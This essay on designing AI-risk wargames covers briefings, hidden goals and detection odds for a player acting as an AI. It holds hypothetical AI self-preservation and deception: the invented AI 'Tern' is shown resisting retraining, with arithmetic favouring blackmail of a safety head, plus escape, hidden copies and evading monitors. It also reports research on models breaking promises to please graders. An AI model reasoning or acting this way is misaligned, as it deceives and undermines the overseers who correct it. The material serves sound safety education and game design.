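Tracking computing power also helps the facilitator to judge attacks. In Optimal China, conventional missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's supply, which made new chips from Taiwan more valuable. If the existing chips equalled 40 months of Taiwanese production and missiles destroyed three quarters of them, a month's output would add 10% to what was left, compared with 2.5% before. Kokotajlo guessed in the Lawfare interview that a tenth of the computing power would make AI research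 about three times slower. By that rule, a faction that lost three quarters of its chips would continue its research at roughly half speed, so its player would still have something to do.

### Why the two results can't be compared

The participant explained the AIs' win in Optimal China mostly by what the humans did, so the AI player's subtler briefing may not have been the main reason. In the Plan A session, the United States proposed the deal from a position of strength. Its alternative was to win the AI race and accept some risk of an AI takeover, so China was willing to take almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans.

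In Optimal China, the government that wanted a treaty had much less influence. Even if China was ahead on safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, it had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk. It also had little time, since play began about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again, with China pressing for a deal from the start.

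A successful pause also limits what an AI player can do, whatever its goals, because the AI stops growing more capable. An AI that gains power by exploiting human conflicts will do better when the United States and China are at odds. The effect of the AI's briefing may therefore depend on the human players' briefings, and two sessions aren't enough to separate these effects. The AI's goals in the Plan A session are also unknown.

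A fair test would combine each human briefing with each of two fixed sets of AI goals, giving four versions of the game. With only one session of each, the results would still depend heavily on luck and on who turned up. Running each version five times would take 20 sessions. If each session lasted four hours and had 8 to 14 people, that would be 640 to 1,120 hours of participants' time. Organisers who can't manage that could at least record the goals their AI player draws and reuse them when they next change the human roles.

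## The Endgame: an AI team without written limits

The AI player in Optimal China had drawn goals, a published specification and several system prompts to work from. In The Endgame, three people played a team called "The AI". They could declare almost any move, and people in the room weren't sure what the team represented.

D. Scott Phoenix designed The Endgame to present to AI executives at a conference. About 40 people tested it in Berkeley, California, shortly before the 2026 conference, after which Phoenix didn't plan to run it again. A game designer who attended the test wrote *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, which criticises the game and proposes a successor. A megagame is a role-playing game for dozens of players in teams. The game designer who wrote the proposal was new to AI safety, so it is a better guide to what makes a game work than to how an advanced AI would behave.

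Teams of three played AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, investors ("Capital"), "The Public" and "The AI". In each of three rounds, the teams made deals and declared their actions, and the facilitator decided what happened. Nobody counted money, chips or staff. OpenAI could release a new model, or China could launch a cyberattack, by announcing it.

### Moves without a limit

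Players couldn't tell what the facilitator would allow. They didn't know whether a company could build chip factories in the Texas desert in a single action, or whether it could do something else in the same round. They also didn't know what would happen if a move wrecked the whole AI industry or clashed with another team's plans. Phoenix trusted them to stay in character and not to claim unlimited power.

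The Endgame's briefing for the AI team had no section on permitted actions, so players could learn the limits only by declaring an action and waiting for a ruling. Intelligence Rising also lets players improvise, but it limits each team to two policy actions a turn. In the AI-box experiment, the AI player can claim nearly anything, but the rules prevent any claim from opening the box.

The lack of written limits was probably hardest on the AI team, since players have a rough idea of what a president can do but not of what a superintelligence can do. If the AI team declares that it has copied itself into a data centre and the facilitator agrees, the facilitator has no stated reason to refuse when the team claims ten more data centres.

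The designer would use five resources to limit what companies can do: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. A lab would need plenty of computing power and some talented researchers to train the newest model, so it could no longer produce one just by saying so. The AI team could gain control of some of these resources later in the game. Even with these limits, the AI team would still need to know how the facilitator judges persuasion, because persuading a general to ignore an order uses no chip factories and hardly any computing power.

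### A superintelligence or a gang of hackers

Testers were also unsure whether the AI team was a superintelligence acting on its own or a group of malicious people using powerful AI models whose safeguards they had broken.

The answer affects nearly every decision in the game. Hackers may want money, the police can arrest them, and a lab can close their accounts. An autonomous AI may want computing power, can copy itself, and might be running inside the lab trying to stop it. A US team that spends a round looking for hackers when its opponent is a superintelligence has wasted a third of the game.

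A briefing should explain what the character is before it lists goals or powers, and some players in The Endgame didn't get that explanation. The designer doesn't say whether the AI players were confused themselves or only their opponents were. A sentence such as *You are a single AI system, and no human controls you* was missing from the AI players' own instructions if they were confused, or from the introduction everyone heard if only their opponents were.

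Uncertainty about who is behind an attack can be useful. In Robot Insurgency, RAND hid the culprit until the second turn but knew the answer from the start. Players can investigate who is responsible only if the facilitator and the AI team have already agreed on the answer.

In the proposed successor, people who misuse AI would belong to the Public, and the AI team would represent only AI that acts by itself. This division is clear, but it omits hackers who release a system that then stops obeying them. A facilitator could cover that case by transferring control of the system from the Public to the AI team at that point.

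### What fits into 90 minutes

Phoenix had light rules because they had to be quick to teach. The designer paraphrases the aim as "granular, but not too granular" and accepts that Phoenix's audience and schedule left little choice. The need to teach quickly is a good reason not to count resources, since 40 newcomers would otherwise have to learn five kinds of token before anyone made a deal.

It is a weaker reason to leave the AI team's role vague. Only three people need the AI's private briefing, and they can read it while the other teams read theirs:

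*You are one AI system, acting on your own. The other teams do not know what you want. Each round, give the facilitator up to two actions in writing. You can break into ordinary computer networks. You cannot build anything physical unless a human does it for you.*

This takes less than half a minute to read and answers both questions that troubled the testers. The public introduction then needs only one more sentence, saying that the AI team is an AI.

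One participant who had also played the AI Futures Project's exercise thought they had maybe learned about as much from The Endgame, which took an hour and a half rather than more than six hours. This is one person's tentative impression, and it doesn't show what they learned from either game. It also doesn't show that an AI player would learn as much in the shorter game, since a deception that takes several rounds to pay off is hard to fit into three. Still, an organiser who can get executives for only an afternoon has some reason to think a short game is worth running.

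The participant who complained about hurried rulings in the AI 2027 exercise had the same complaint about The Endgame. If a game has forty players in teams of three and the facilitator spends ten minutes of each round on rulings, each of the roughly 13 teams gets about 46 seconds. A longer session doesn't necessarily help, because it may just add more rounds to judge.

Light rules shorten preparation but slow the game, because the facilitator has to decide on the spot every limit that the rules leave out. If the game tracked resources, the facilitator would have fewer of these decisions to make, since a lab without enough computing power couldn't train a model. An easier remedy is to add a second facilitator who works only with the AI team and hears its plans while the other players are still negotiating.

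### Abilities unlocked by tier

The designer's successor game might begin in early 2027. The designer thinks it unrealistic for an autonomous superintelligence to be running by then, so the AI players would start as spectators. Labs would earn capital from every new model, but any model might be dangerous. A mildly dangerous one might find hundreds of unknown flaws in a security company's software, while the most dangerous kind would try to kill everyone.

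As the labs released better models, the AI team would gain abilities. The designer suggests several but doesn't assign them to tiers, beyond saying that the AI should be almost unstoppable by "Tier 6 or whatever". The table is one way to fill in the rest. The order of the middle tiers and the entries in the last column are invented.

| Tier | New ability | What the other teams can still do |
|---|---|---|
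| 1 | None; the AI players watch | Delay the next model |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | Fix the flaws or take the model offline |
| 3 | Persuading people to act for it | Question the people it advises |
| 4 | Controlling money and computing power | Freeze accounts and shut data centres, if they act together |
| 5 | Controlling military units | Fight, with heavy losses |
| 6 | Near-total superiority | Drop everything else to fight it, perhaps too late |

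Only the AI team and the facilitator would know the current tier. The designer considers this essential, because people fear a misaligned superintelligence for how likely it is to surprise them. But if each public release raises the AI by one tier, anyone can work out the tier by counting releases. The facilitator therefore needs a hidden step, such as rolling a die after each release and telling only the AI team whether it has moved up. The same roll could also decide the risk that the designer already wants each model to carry.

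Without some way to estimate the tier, the human teams would just be guessing. The designer doubts that AI safety nonprofits would make a good team and suggests that the facilitator use them to set benchmarks instead. A benchmark result could be *at least Tier 3*, since an AI can hide an ability more easily than fake one.

The news could provide other clues. In Watch the Skies!, another megagame, one player runs the global news network and writes hourly bulletins based on interviews with the others. A journalist in the new game might connect a strange bank transfer mentioned by one team with a power cut mentioned by another, so the AI team would have good reason to befriend that journalist.

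### Nothing to do, then nothing to stop it

Starting the AI players as spectators would repeat a problem the designer had noticed in Phoenix's game. An earlier version included the European Union, but its players found little to do, and the tested version left it out. The Public team spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then tried to overthrow the US government, and the game ended before anyone learned whether the coup had worked. The designer wonders whether the chipmaker TSMC would be too dull a role, since it would only build chips, perhaps expand abroad and try to avoid being blown up, and a spectating AI team would have even less to do.

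The AI players' chance to act would also depend on other people being reckless enough to release models. If the labs agreed to stop, the three AI players might spend the entire game watching. Somebody might then release a model out of politeness, which would spoil the game as a test of whether people would pause. Paying the labs for each model makes a long pause less likely but doesn't give the AI players anything to do during one.

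The simplest solution is to let them play the AI as an ordinary product until it becomes dangerous. When the OpenAI team asks its model for help with a chip design or a speech, an AI player writes the answer. This gives the players something to do from the first round, shows them what each company is planning and earns them trust that they can exploit later. If answering requests takes too long, the briefing could turn watching into spying: *You may listen to any team that uses AI, but you may not speak.*

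A reader of the proposal suggested having an online audience play the AI together, thinking much faster than the human players. This would also solve the idleness problem, because viewers can leave and come back. But someone would have to turn hundreds of suggestions into one move, and anyone in the room with a phone could follow the plotting unless the audience used a private channel.

The top tier has the opposite problem, because once the AI is almost unstoppable, little the human teams do will matter. The designer defends this imbalance by arguing that an even contest from the first turn would be boring and unlike reality, where people would lose slowly and then suddenly. If that is right, the most important rounds come before the top tier, while the AI still looks manageable. An ending the players can't change is then fair if they had real chances to prevent it.

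Making 40 people play on after that point would teach them little. When the AI reaches Tier 6, the facilitator could allow one last round for a worldwide response, then stop the game. In the debrief, the AI team could reveal which tier it had reached by the end of each round, and the group could look for the last moment when a shutdown would have worked.

### When the AI wins, everyone else loses

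The designer rejected an ordinary race for points, because controlling a certain share of the world's data centres would hardly count as winning if superintelligence then killed everyone. The designer also considered having no win conditions and seeing what happened, which seemed more scientific but less satisfying to play.

Under the remaining option, each team has its own specific win condition, probably known to all, and everyone else loses if the AI achieves its aim. Semi-cooperative board games often work this way, with players holding back a common threat while looking for chances to sabotage each other. This is a reasonable model of an AI race, in which companies and governments share a danger but still want to beat one another.

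The weakness is that a team with no hope of winning has no reason to care who does. If Meta's team is far behind in the final round, its players lose whether OpenAI or the AI wins, so they could threaten to help the AI unless somebody pays them. A real company would consider human extinction worse than losing a market.

The rule can also mislead a team that still has a chance of winning. Suppose Anthropic's team can spend the last round either pursuing its own win condition or helping to contain the AI. If it pursues its own, the AI has a 40% chance of winning, and Anthropic has a 50% chance of succeeding if the AI fails. If it helps with containment, the first figure falls to 30% and the second to 40%. A team that cares only about winning should pursue its own win condition, which gives it a 30% overall chance of victory instead of 28%. But if surviving without winning counts as half a victory,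 containment is better, with an expected score of 0.49 against 0.45. The briefing should therefore rank three results for every human team: winning, surviving without a win, and losing to the AI.

A shared loss also makes the AI everyone's enemy from the start. The AI 2027 exercise avoids this by rolling for the AI's values. An organiser who wants players to decide whether to trust the AI could keep its win condition secret and sometimes let it win together with a human team, as an aligned newcomer does in Kokotajlo's design for StarCraft.

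## How specific the hidden goals are and where they come from

When a malfunctioning AI in Space Station 13 needs eight cyborgs, its player can count them to know whether it has succeeded. The published account of The Endgame mentions no goal for its AI team. Most games fall between these two in how specific the AI's goal is.

A goal's wording is tight if two strangers who read it would agree, at the end of the game, on whether the AI achieved it. Separately, a goal may follow a threat model, which is a reasoned account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. It follows one closely if published work explains how a real system might acquire that goal. The placements in this table are judgements, and the table omits Intelligence Rising because nobody plays the AI in that game.

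| Game | The AI's goal | Wording | Link to published threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box experiment | Get the gatekeeper to release it | Very tight | Partial: escape is a standard worry, but the rules don't explain why the AI wants it |
| Space Station 13 | One objective from a fixed list | Very tight | Slight: the game assigns a motive without a cause |
| The Treacherous Turn, starter scenario | Maximise expressions of happiness | Tight, apart from what counts as an expression | Close: the AI pursues a measurement in place of the thing measured |
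| AI 2027 exercise, Adler's session | Put its own survival above what is right for humanity | Medium: a clear ranking of vague terms | Close: an AI needs to survive to achieve almost anything else |
| Optimal China | Seek power within ethical limits, and partly follow the specification | Loose | Very close: the AI absorbed some of its developers' intentions and missed others |
| The Endgame | None reported | Open | Unclear: testers couldn't tell whether the AI acted alone |

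A hidden goal's specificity and its realism vary independently. Space Station 13 and the nursing-home scenario both give the player something to count, but only the nursing home's goal resembles a mistake that AI developers might make. A designer can therefore make a goal realistic without wording it vaguely.

### One goal in three wordings

Suppose that Tern, the invented AI, runs its company's experiments, and that its training rewarded it for completing them. A designer could write the resulting goal as a quantity, as ranked priorities or as an open theme:

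- *Maximise the number of experiments that you and your later versions complete in the next 20 months.*
- *Never tell your developers a direct lie. Subject to that, keep your present goals. Subject to both, complete as many experiments as you can.*
- *You have come to care about the research more than about the people who ask for it.*

Early in the game, the developers notice Tern cutting corners and propose to retrain it, which would take a month.

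With the quantity, the player can work out whether Tern should accept retraining. Tern completes 1,000 experiments a month, so it expects 20,000 if nothing changes. If retraining would make it 10% faster, the total rises to 20,900 despite the lost month, and Tern should volunteer. If retraining would make it more careful and 10% slower, the total falls to 17,100. Tern should then resist by any method that loses it fewer than 2,900 experiments, including blackmailing the head of safety, which loses it none.

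The ranked priorities lead to a different decision. Tern ranks keeping its goals above completing experiments, so it opposes any retraining that would change them, even if it would work faster afterwards. But it ranks honesty above both. It may argue against the plan, point to urgent work or decline to discuss the matter, but it can't say yes if a developer asks outright whether it wants to be retrained. The humans can therefore learn something by asking, which they couldn't do with an AI that cared only about the number of experiments and would give whatever answer protected it.

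The open theme allows different responses. One player might welcome retraining because it will improve the research. Another might decide that the developers have become an obstacle and copy Tern to a rival's servers. A third might offer to cooperate in return for choosing the next project. All three responses fit the theme, so the facilitator has no grounds for objecting that Tern wouldn't do that.

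### Repeatable play or inventive play

A specific goal lets an organiser compare sessions. If someone else plays Tern next week, the retraining arithmetic will be the same, so a different outcome probably comes from something else, such as a more alert company team. The debrief is also simpler, because the group can check each of Tern's moves against the count.

The drawback is that Tern may become a caricature. The first wording doesn't discourage blackmail, so a conscientious player will consider it in the first round. Once the other players recognise an AI that will do anything for one number, they have little reason to look for subtler trouble.

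Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, criticises a similar habit among people who think about advanced AI. They often treat a powerful agent as maximising a single measure of value, which encourages them to imagine long-term goals with no principles to restrain them. Kokotajlo uses "goals" mainly for the consequences an agent wants and "principles" for other properties of its actions, such as whether they involve lying or breaking a promise. In the discussion under the forum version, *What goals will AIs have?*, the post's author wondered whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" would have been better than "goals". A designer can easily address this by adding one principle to a tight goal, like the ban on direct lies in the ranked version, and the goal will still be easy to judge.

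An open theme suits a game about possible futures, but it makes the result depend on who plays the AI. If Tern escapes in one session but not in the next, the humans may have improved their security, or the second player may have been more cautious.

Leaving some of an AI's goals open may also be more realistic. Kokotajlo compares future AI systems to two friends who profess the same values, then discover in an introductory philosophy class that they disagree strongly about runaway trolleys and utopias. Their values were consistent in ordinary life but didn't determine an answer to strange questions. An AI's goals may likewise be stable in situations like those it met in training and unpredictable elsewhere, although the AI would still act competently. Crisis games consist largely of strange situations, so Tern's goals may be clear in the laboratory but unclear once a general has seized the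 company.

A briefing can let the player reinterpret the goal in a new situation without becoming impossible to judge: *If something happens that your training never covered, decide what your goal now means, write it down for the facilitator and keep to it.* The player may do this once, and at the debrief the group can see from the note when and how the goal's meaning changed.

### Rival guesses about what training produces

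Threat-model writing gives a designer motives and explains them. *AI Goals Forecast* is especially useful because it sets out competing hypotheses about Agent-3, the fictional AI in AI 2027 that does the work of a human research engineer. Agent-3's company puts about 95% of its research effort into making it more capable and a smaller effort into training it to follow a written specification.

Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely each kind of goal is to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. The figures add up to more than 100% because several kinds can feature at once. The lines for Tern are invented.

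| What the AI ends up pursuing | A matching line for Tern | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | *Follow the rules, even if breaking them would score better.* | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | *Do what your developers meant, even where the rules differ.* | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | *Follow the rules, but read each one in the way that hinders you least.* | 70% | 40% | 50% |
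| Reward | *Do whatever would score highest.* | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that tended to bring reward in training | *Gain influence over what the company does next.* | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | *Write your own goal and give it to the facilitator in a sealed envelope.* | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The third line may be the most playable. Kokotajlo imagines Agent-3 working on its company's research under a specification that tells it to act in humanity's best interests. It might reflect and conclude that humanity would be better off if AI progress slowed down. But reflection takes time from its tasks, so training will tend to favour the conclusion that the company's plans are good for everyone. A player with this briefing hardly has to lie, because the AI sincerely believes that it is following the rules, and the human players can question Tern for an hour without catching it in a lie.

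The argument for expecting an AI to make reward its goal is that an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower than one that wants only to score, and training will correct the difference. Kokotajlo lists several replies. Training is finite, and such conflicts may be too rare to matter. Most people aren't obsessed with their own brain's reward system, although it shaped them. Developers could also test for this goal by rewarding something the specification plainly forbids and seeing whether the AI does it. Larsen's estimate of 5% is a tenth of Kokotajlo's, so a designer who gives Tern this motive is choosing one whose likelihood is disputed even within one team.

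An experiment with a small neural network shows how an AI can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward. Researchers trained the network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese towards the top right. When they moved it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top-right corner. For a general-purpose AI, the equivalent of the corner might be money, information or influence, since these help with many tasks. AI 2027 gives its most dangerous system, Agent-4, goals of this kind, whereas Agent-3's goals are a heavily distorted version of its specification.

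The team also expected mixtures of goals. In a weighted compromise, the AI constantly trades one goal against another, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal until some condition switches it to another. Kokotajlo's example is a careerist who rarely thinks about humanity but would make a large sacrifice to save a child drowning nearby. All three forecasters gave at least an 80% chance that if-else compromises feature prominently.

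*Do whatever scores best, unless the rules plainly forbid it* would make a good briefing, though none of the goals in the comparison of games takes this form. Under this briefing, Tern accepts retraining if the rules plainly require it to, but if they require only that it "support reasonable oversight", its player looks for a reading under which this particular retraining is unreasonable. This gives the company team a reason to draft its rules carefully before the crisis.

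These figures are guesses from April 2025 about a fictional system, and the team said it was extremely uncertain. They are most useful as a record of which motives informed people take seriously.

### Evidence that a model can learn to please its grader

Later experiments support one of the disputed hypotheses. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied whether training taught a version of OpenAI's o3 to please its grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. This is hard to test because a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

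The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what the model believed about its grader. They took saved copies of the model from four points in a capabilities training run with no safety training. They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the model's users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. An invented European law, which the model had little reason to care about, served as a control.

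They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy wrote in the style its documents said the grader liked, the difference between them measured how much the grader's preference influenced the model. The other authority had to have the opposite preference, because a model that had learned only that the grader liked single quotation marks might infer that users liked them too, and use them to be helpful.

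On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew from the early copies to the late ones, though the growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The balance between the other authorities changed much less.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader wanted honesty. For an early copy the figures were 40% and 24%, so the belief made much less difference. The late copy had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the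 documents, so they hadn't taught it to cheat, and the belief that the grader wanted honesty had made it keep its promise more often.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports checks of the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one, the grader's average pull on a simple coding choice was 86 points, up from 33 without that training. In the other, it rose from 2 to 15. The main result still comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. It shows that training can push a model towards its grader, but not that most advanced AIs will end up this way or that they would plot for months.

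For a game, the finding suggests a motive other than the usual wish for power: *You want a high score from whoever is grading you.* The facilitator then has to tell Tern's player each round who is checking Tern's work and what they reward. The human players can influence Tern by bluffing. If the company announces an honesty audit and Tern believes it, Tern behaves honestly, whether or not anyone carries out the audit.

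A designer can also split reward-seeking into two motives. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Two Tern players briefed with these different motives would make the same moves under supervision. When supervision ended, the first would have lost what it was pursuing, and the second would be free to start on its real plan. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues more broadly that a focus on reward alone misses related motives that are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

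### Three headings for the briefing sheet

An AI's motive means little to its player without a setting. Stix and colleagues offer a way to describe one, although they wrote for officials who want to limit what AI systems can do. They set aside the behaviours that a system is able or inclined to produce, because researchers haven't agreed on which of these could lead to loss of control. They concentrate instead on deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people outside the system can change. A designer can use all three as headings:

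| Heading | Entry on Tern's sheet |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | *You run experiments and write training code inside a large AI company.* |
| Affordances | *You can run code on the research servers, message any employee and open cloud accounts.* |
| Permissions | *You may spend up to $10,000 on an experiment. You may not open a cloud account without a manager's approval.* |

The risk an AI system poses depends on its deployment context, which includes both its job and where it does that job. An AI that transcribes old documents for the military poses a different risk from one that helps the military choose targets. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as settings where a malfunction could have severe consequences. These settings suit an AI player because a crisis game needs something to go wrong quickly. Tern's job in AI research also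 lets it help build its own successor.

For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the system needs it and listing every action it would make possible. The AI player could use this list almost as a plan. With control of cloud accounts, for example, Tern could assign itself more computing power or raise its own access rights. A facilitator who writes out such a list before the session will have fewer unexpected actions to rule on.

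The company team can use the same questions to decide what to take away from Tern. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions make a system less useful, so restrictions should also set the team back in the game. For example, if the team withdraws Tern's access to the staff chat, Tern can no longer flatter the engineers, but the company's research slows down.

The sheet also needs a goal for Tern and a list of its capabilities, which these headings leave out. To write them, the designer has to choose among competing threat models.

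### Does the game only confirm its briefing?

That choice makes the reasoning circular. If a designer who believes that advanced AIs will seek power writes *seek power* on the AI player's sheet, and the player does so, the session is no evidence of how real AIs would behave. The players may still leave more convinced that AIs will seek power, because they saw it happen in the game.

A list of warning signs can cause the same trouble. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators for governments and companies to monitor:

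- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an objective that its developers didn't intend
- gradual drift in the model's behaviour

They also define warning levels from 0 to 5, and one mark of Level 4 is three or more indicators converging in a single case. Suppose a designer turns the list of indicators into instructions, telling Tern's player to lie, collect servers and avoid shutdown. A team of officials using the same framework will soon find three indicators and declare Level 4. The exercise gives them practice with the framework, which may be worth an afternoon, but it doesn't show them whether a real system would display those signs or whether a dangerous one might display none of them.

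The best reply is to draw the goal from several threat models, including some in which the AI is harmless. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers accounts in which a powerful AI suddenly breaks out of a laboratory and others in which society slowly comes to depend on AI. In some, the AI takes control deliberately, with or without human help, and in others nobody intends the outcome. Any single choice is also likely to be wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that an AI's exact goal is very hard to predict, and recalled giving one particular goal a probability of maybe 10% or 20%.

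The six lines for Tern in the forecast table would work as a deck of cards. The first two describe an AI that most players would be glad to have, if its rules and developers are decent. A seventh card could cover accidents. Stix and colleagues expect that systems might still malfunction occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, so the card might read: *You want what your developers want. In round three you will misread an order and shut down the wrong data centre.* The other players would then have to decide whether the shutdown was a mistake or an attack.

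With a mixed deck, the results can also contradict the designer's expectations. Before the debrief, the human players could agree on which of the seven cards they think Tern holds. If each card is equally likely, luck alone would produce about two correct guesses in 14 sessions, and six or more less than 1% of the time. A group that keeps naming the influence-seeking card when Tern is harmless learns that it tends to suspect that motive where it is absent. However, the test only measures how well people recognise a motive that another person is acting out, and a real AI might express the same motive quite differently.

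A varied deck still reflects the assumptions of the people who wrote it. The forecasters gave "something else" a 50% to 90% chance of featuring prominently, so by their own estimate the list is probably incomplete. The sealed-envelope card lets a player add to the list, but only what that player can imagine.

Drawing the goal at random also leaves other assumptions fixed, such as how persuasive the facilitator lets Tern be. An organiser can vary those too, but seven goals and two levels of persuasiveness already make 14 different games.

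## Keeping the AI player neither unbeatable nor helpless

The AI player's chance of achieving its goal depends on four things the organiser controls: the AI's abilities, how many actions it gets and what resources they require, what each side knows, and how the facilitator decides results. An AI with superb hacking skills will still fail if the facilitator finds every plan far-fetched.

*REAIM War Game*, which De Nooijer and Stolk wrote for an international summit on military AI, uses all four controls. Teams of students play states, companies, insurgents and criminals who use AI in a fictional conflict, and nobody plays an AI. Each AI ability has a card with up to three levels, and each turn opens one more level to research. Teams pay for research, which succeeds 40% to 80% of the time. A platoon can carry one ability, and a ship can carry four. Most factions may hand in up to two written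 orders a turn for actions in cyberspace. Cards stay face down until their owners use them. To decide a result, the facilitator hears arguments for and against, sets the chance of success in steps of 10% and calls for a roll of a ten-sided die.

These controls would also work for an AI player, but an organiser can't learn from a rulebook how strongly each one affects who wins. A small calculation gives a rough idea.

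### A dice model of a covert AI

This illustrative model doesn't come from any published game. Each turn, Tern's player makes one secret move and rolls one to four dice, depending on Tern's ability. The move succeeds if any die shows a 5 or 6. The humans have a fixed chance of detecting each move. If they detect one, it is cancelled and they win. Tern wins if it gets three successes before being detected, and there is no turn limit.

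One die fails two times in three, so *n* dice all fail with probability (2/3)ⁿ. The chance of success is therefore *p* = 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. If *d* is the chance of detection, each turn ends in one of three ways:

- detection, with probability *d*
- an undetected success, with probability (1 − *d*)*p*
- an undetected failure, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)

A failure leaves both sides where they were. Without a turn limit, failures make the game longer but don't affect who wins. What matters is whether the next success comes before detection, and the chance of that is

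*s* = (1 − *d*)*p* / [(1 − *d*)*p* + *d*]

Tern has to manage this three times to win, so its chance of winning is *s*³. With two dice and a 1 in 6 chance of detection, *p* is 5/9 and *s* is 25/34, or about 74%, so Tern wins 40% of games. The table gives the results for other values.

| Dice | Success per undetected move | Tern wins if detection is 1 in 20 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
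| 1 | 33% | 64% | 24% | 6% |
| 2 | 56% | 76% | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 70% | 81% | 47% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% | 51% | 23% |

Each extra die helps the AI less than the one before. With a 1 in 6 chance of detection, even an AI whose undetected moves always succeeded would win only 58% of games, because it would still have to escape detection three times. The chance of detection has a larger effect than the number of dice. Tern does slightly worse with four dice and a 1 in 3 chance of detection than with one die and a 1 in 6 chance. An organiser whose AI keeps winning should therefore look at what the human players can see before reducing the AI's powers.

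A time limit changes this. Suppose the game lasts four rounds and the humans win if time runs out. With a 1 in 6 chance of detection, Tern wins 21% of games with two dice and one move a round. A second move each round, with its own risk of detection, raises this to 38%. Giving Tern four dice instead raises it to 45%, because failures now use up limited time. Most crisis games have only a few rounds, so an AI player with weak abilities needs more actions or an early start.

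The model leaves out nearly everything the players do. Its odds never change, whereas in a real game the AI grows more capable and the humans more suspicious. Detection happens all at once, although players usually collect clues and argue about them. Tern can't lie low after nearly being caught, and the humans can't shut down an innocent system by mistake. The quality of a plan doesn't affect its chance of success. The percentages are useful for comparing settings, but they don't predict how often Tern would win a real session.

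Playtests won't quickly correct them either. An AI with a 40% chance of winning each game will win at least three of its first four about 18% of the time, so an organiser who weakens the AI after such a run may be reacting to chance.

### What each side can see

In *Wargaming*, a set of lecture slides from the UK Defence Academy, Mouat (2025) distinguishes open games from closed ones. Everyone in an open game sees all the forces and knows all the rules, while players in a closed game have limited information, and different sides may even have different rules. Most games fall somewhere in between. In the standard closed layout, teams sit in separate rooms and send orders to an umpire, who keeps a master map and sends back reports.

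A game can also be partly closed. Wargame Developments (2019), a wargaming group's handbook of game types, describes a map on which players see where every force is but not how strong it is, because its strength is marked on the underside of the counter. This would suit an AI. Everyone could know that Tern works at the defence ministry without knowing what it can do there.

The organiser first has to decide how much Tern learns about the humans' talks. An AI inside a company can plausibly read staff messages but not hear a conversation in the car park. The REAIM game uses a WhatsApp group to represent social media, and an organiser could similarly give each human team a group chat that Tern's player can read. The humans then have to choose between sending messages, which reach everyone quickly, and talking in person, which is slower but private.

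This works only if private conversations are really private. In a single room, Tern's player will overhear things that Tern couldn't know, and few people can ignore what they have heard. Separate rooms need more space and more facilitators. A simpler solution is for Tern's player to leave during negotiations and receive a short written report of whatever Tern could have picked up. The player also gets quiet time to plan.

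The humans' chance of detecting Tern depends on what they see of it. In the REAIM game, a team that wants to use an AI ability in an argument must turn over the card to prove it has that ability. A similar rule would give Tern's player a dilemma, since every impressive feat would show the humans what to guard against. The REAIM facilitators also announce cyberspace orders without naming the team behind them, although a badly failed order or another team's defences may expose the team. If Tern's moves appear among those of hackers and foreign governments, the humans can see that somebody has broken into a bank but still have to work out who.

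The human players need to know roughly how well their precautions work. If the company can pay for log checks that raise the chance of detection from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3, its players should know that the checks make a large difference, even if they don't know the exact odds. Otherwise they can't sensibly weigh the checks against another month of research. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* recommends incomplete information as a way to put pressure on players' decisions, provided it is realistic and appropriate.

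Hidden positions also cause disputes. If Tern's player announces in round five that a spare copy has been running in Norway since round two, the others may suspect the player has just invented it. Wargame Developments describes an old remedy, in which a player who hides troops at the start draws a sketch of their positions that the group can check if there is an argument. Tern's player could write down each copy's location and give the note to the facilitator in the round Tern makes the copy.

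Disguising the scenario can keep players from immediately suspecting the AI. Members of Wargame Developments sometimes disguised scenarios to stop players from using hindsight. One game turned the loss of the British battleship *Prince of Wales* to Japanese torpedo bombers into a story about an Italian ship off an invaded colony. An organiser could similarly advertise the exercise as being about a trade war in which every government happens to have an AI adviser. The disguise will work only once with any group, and some officials may resent being misled about the subject.

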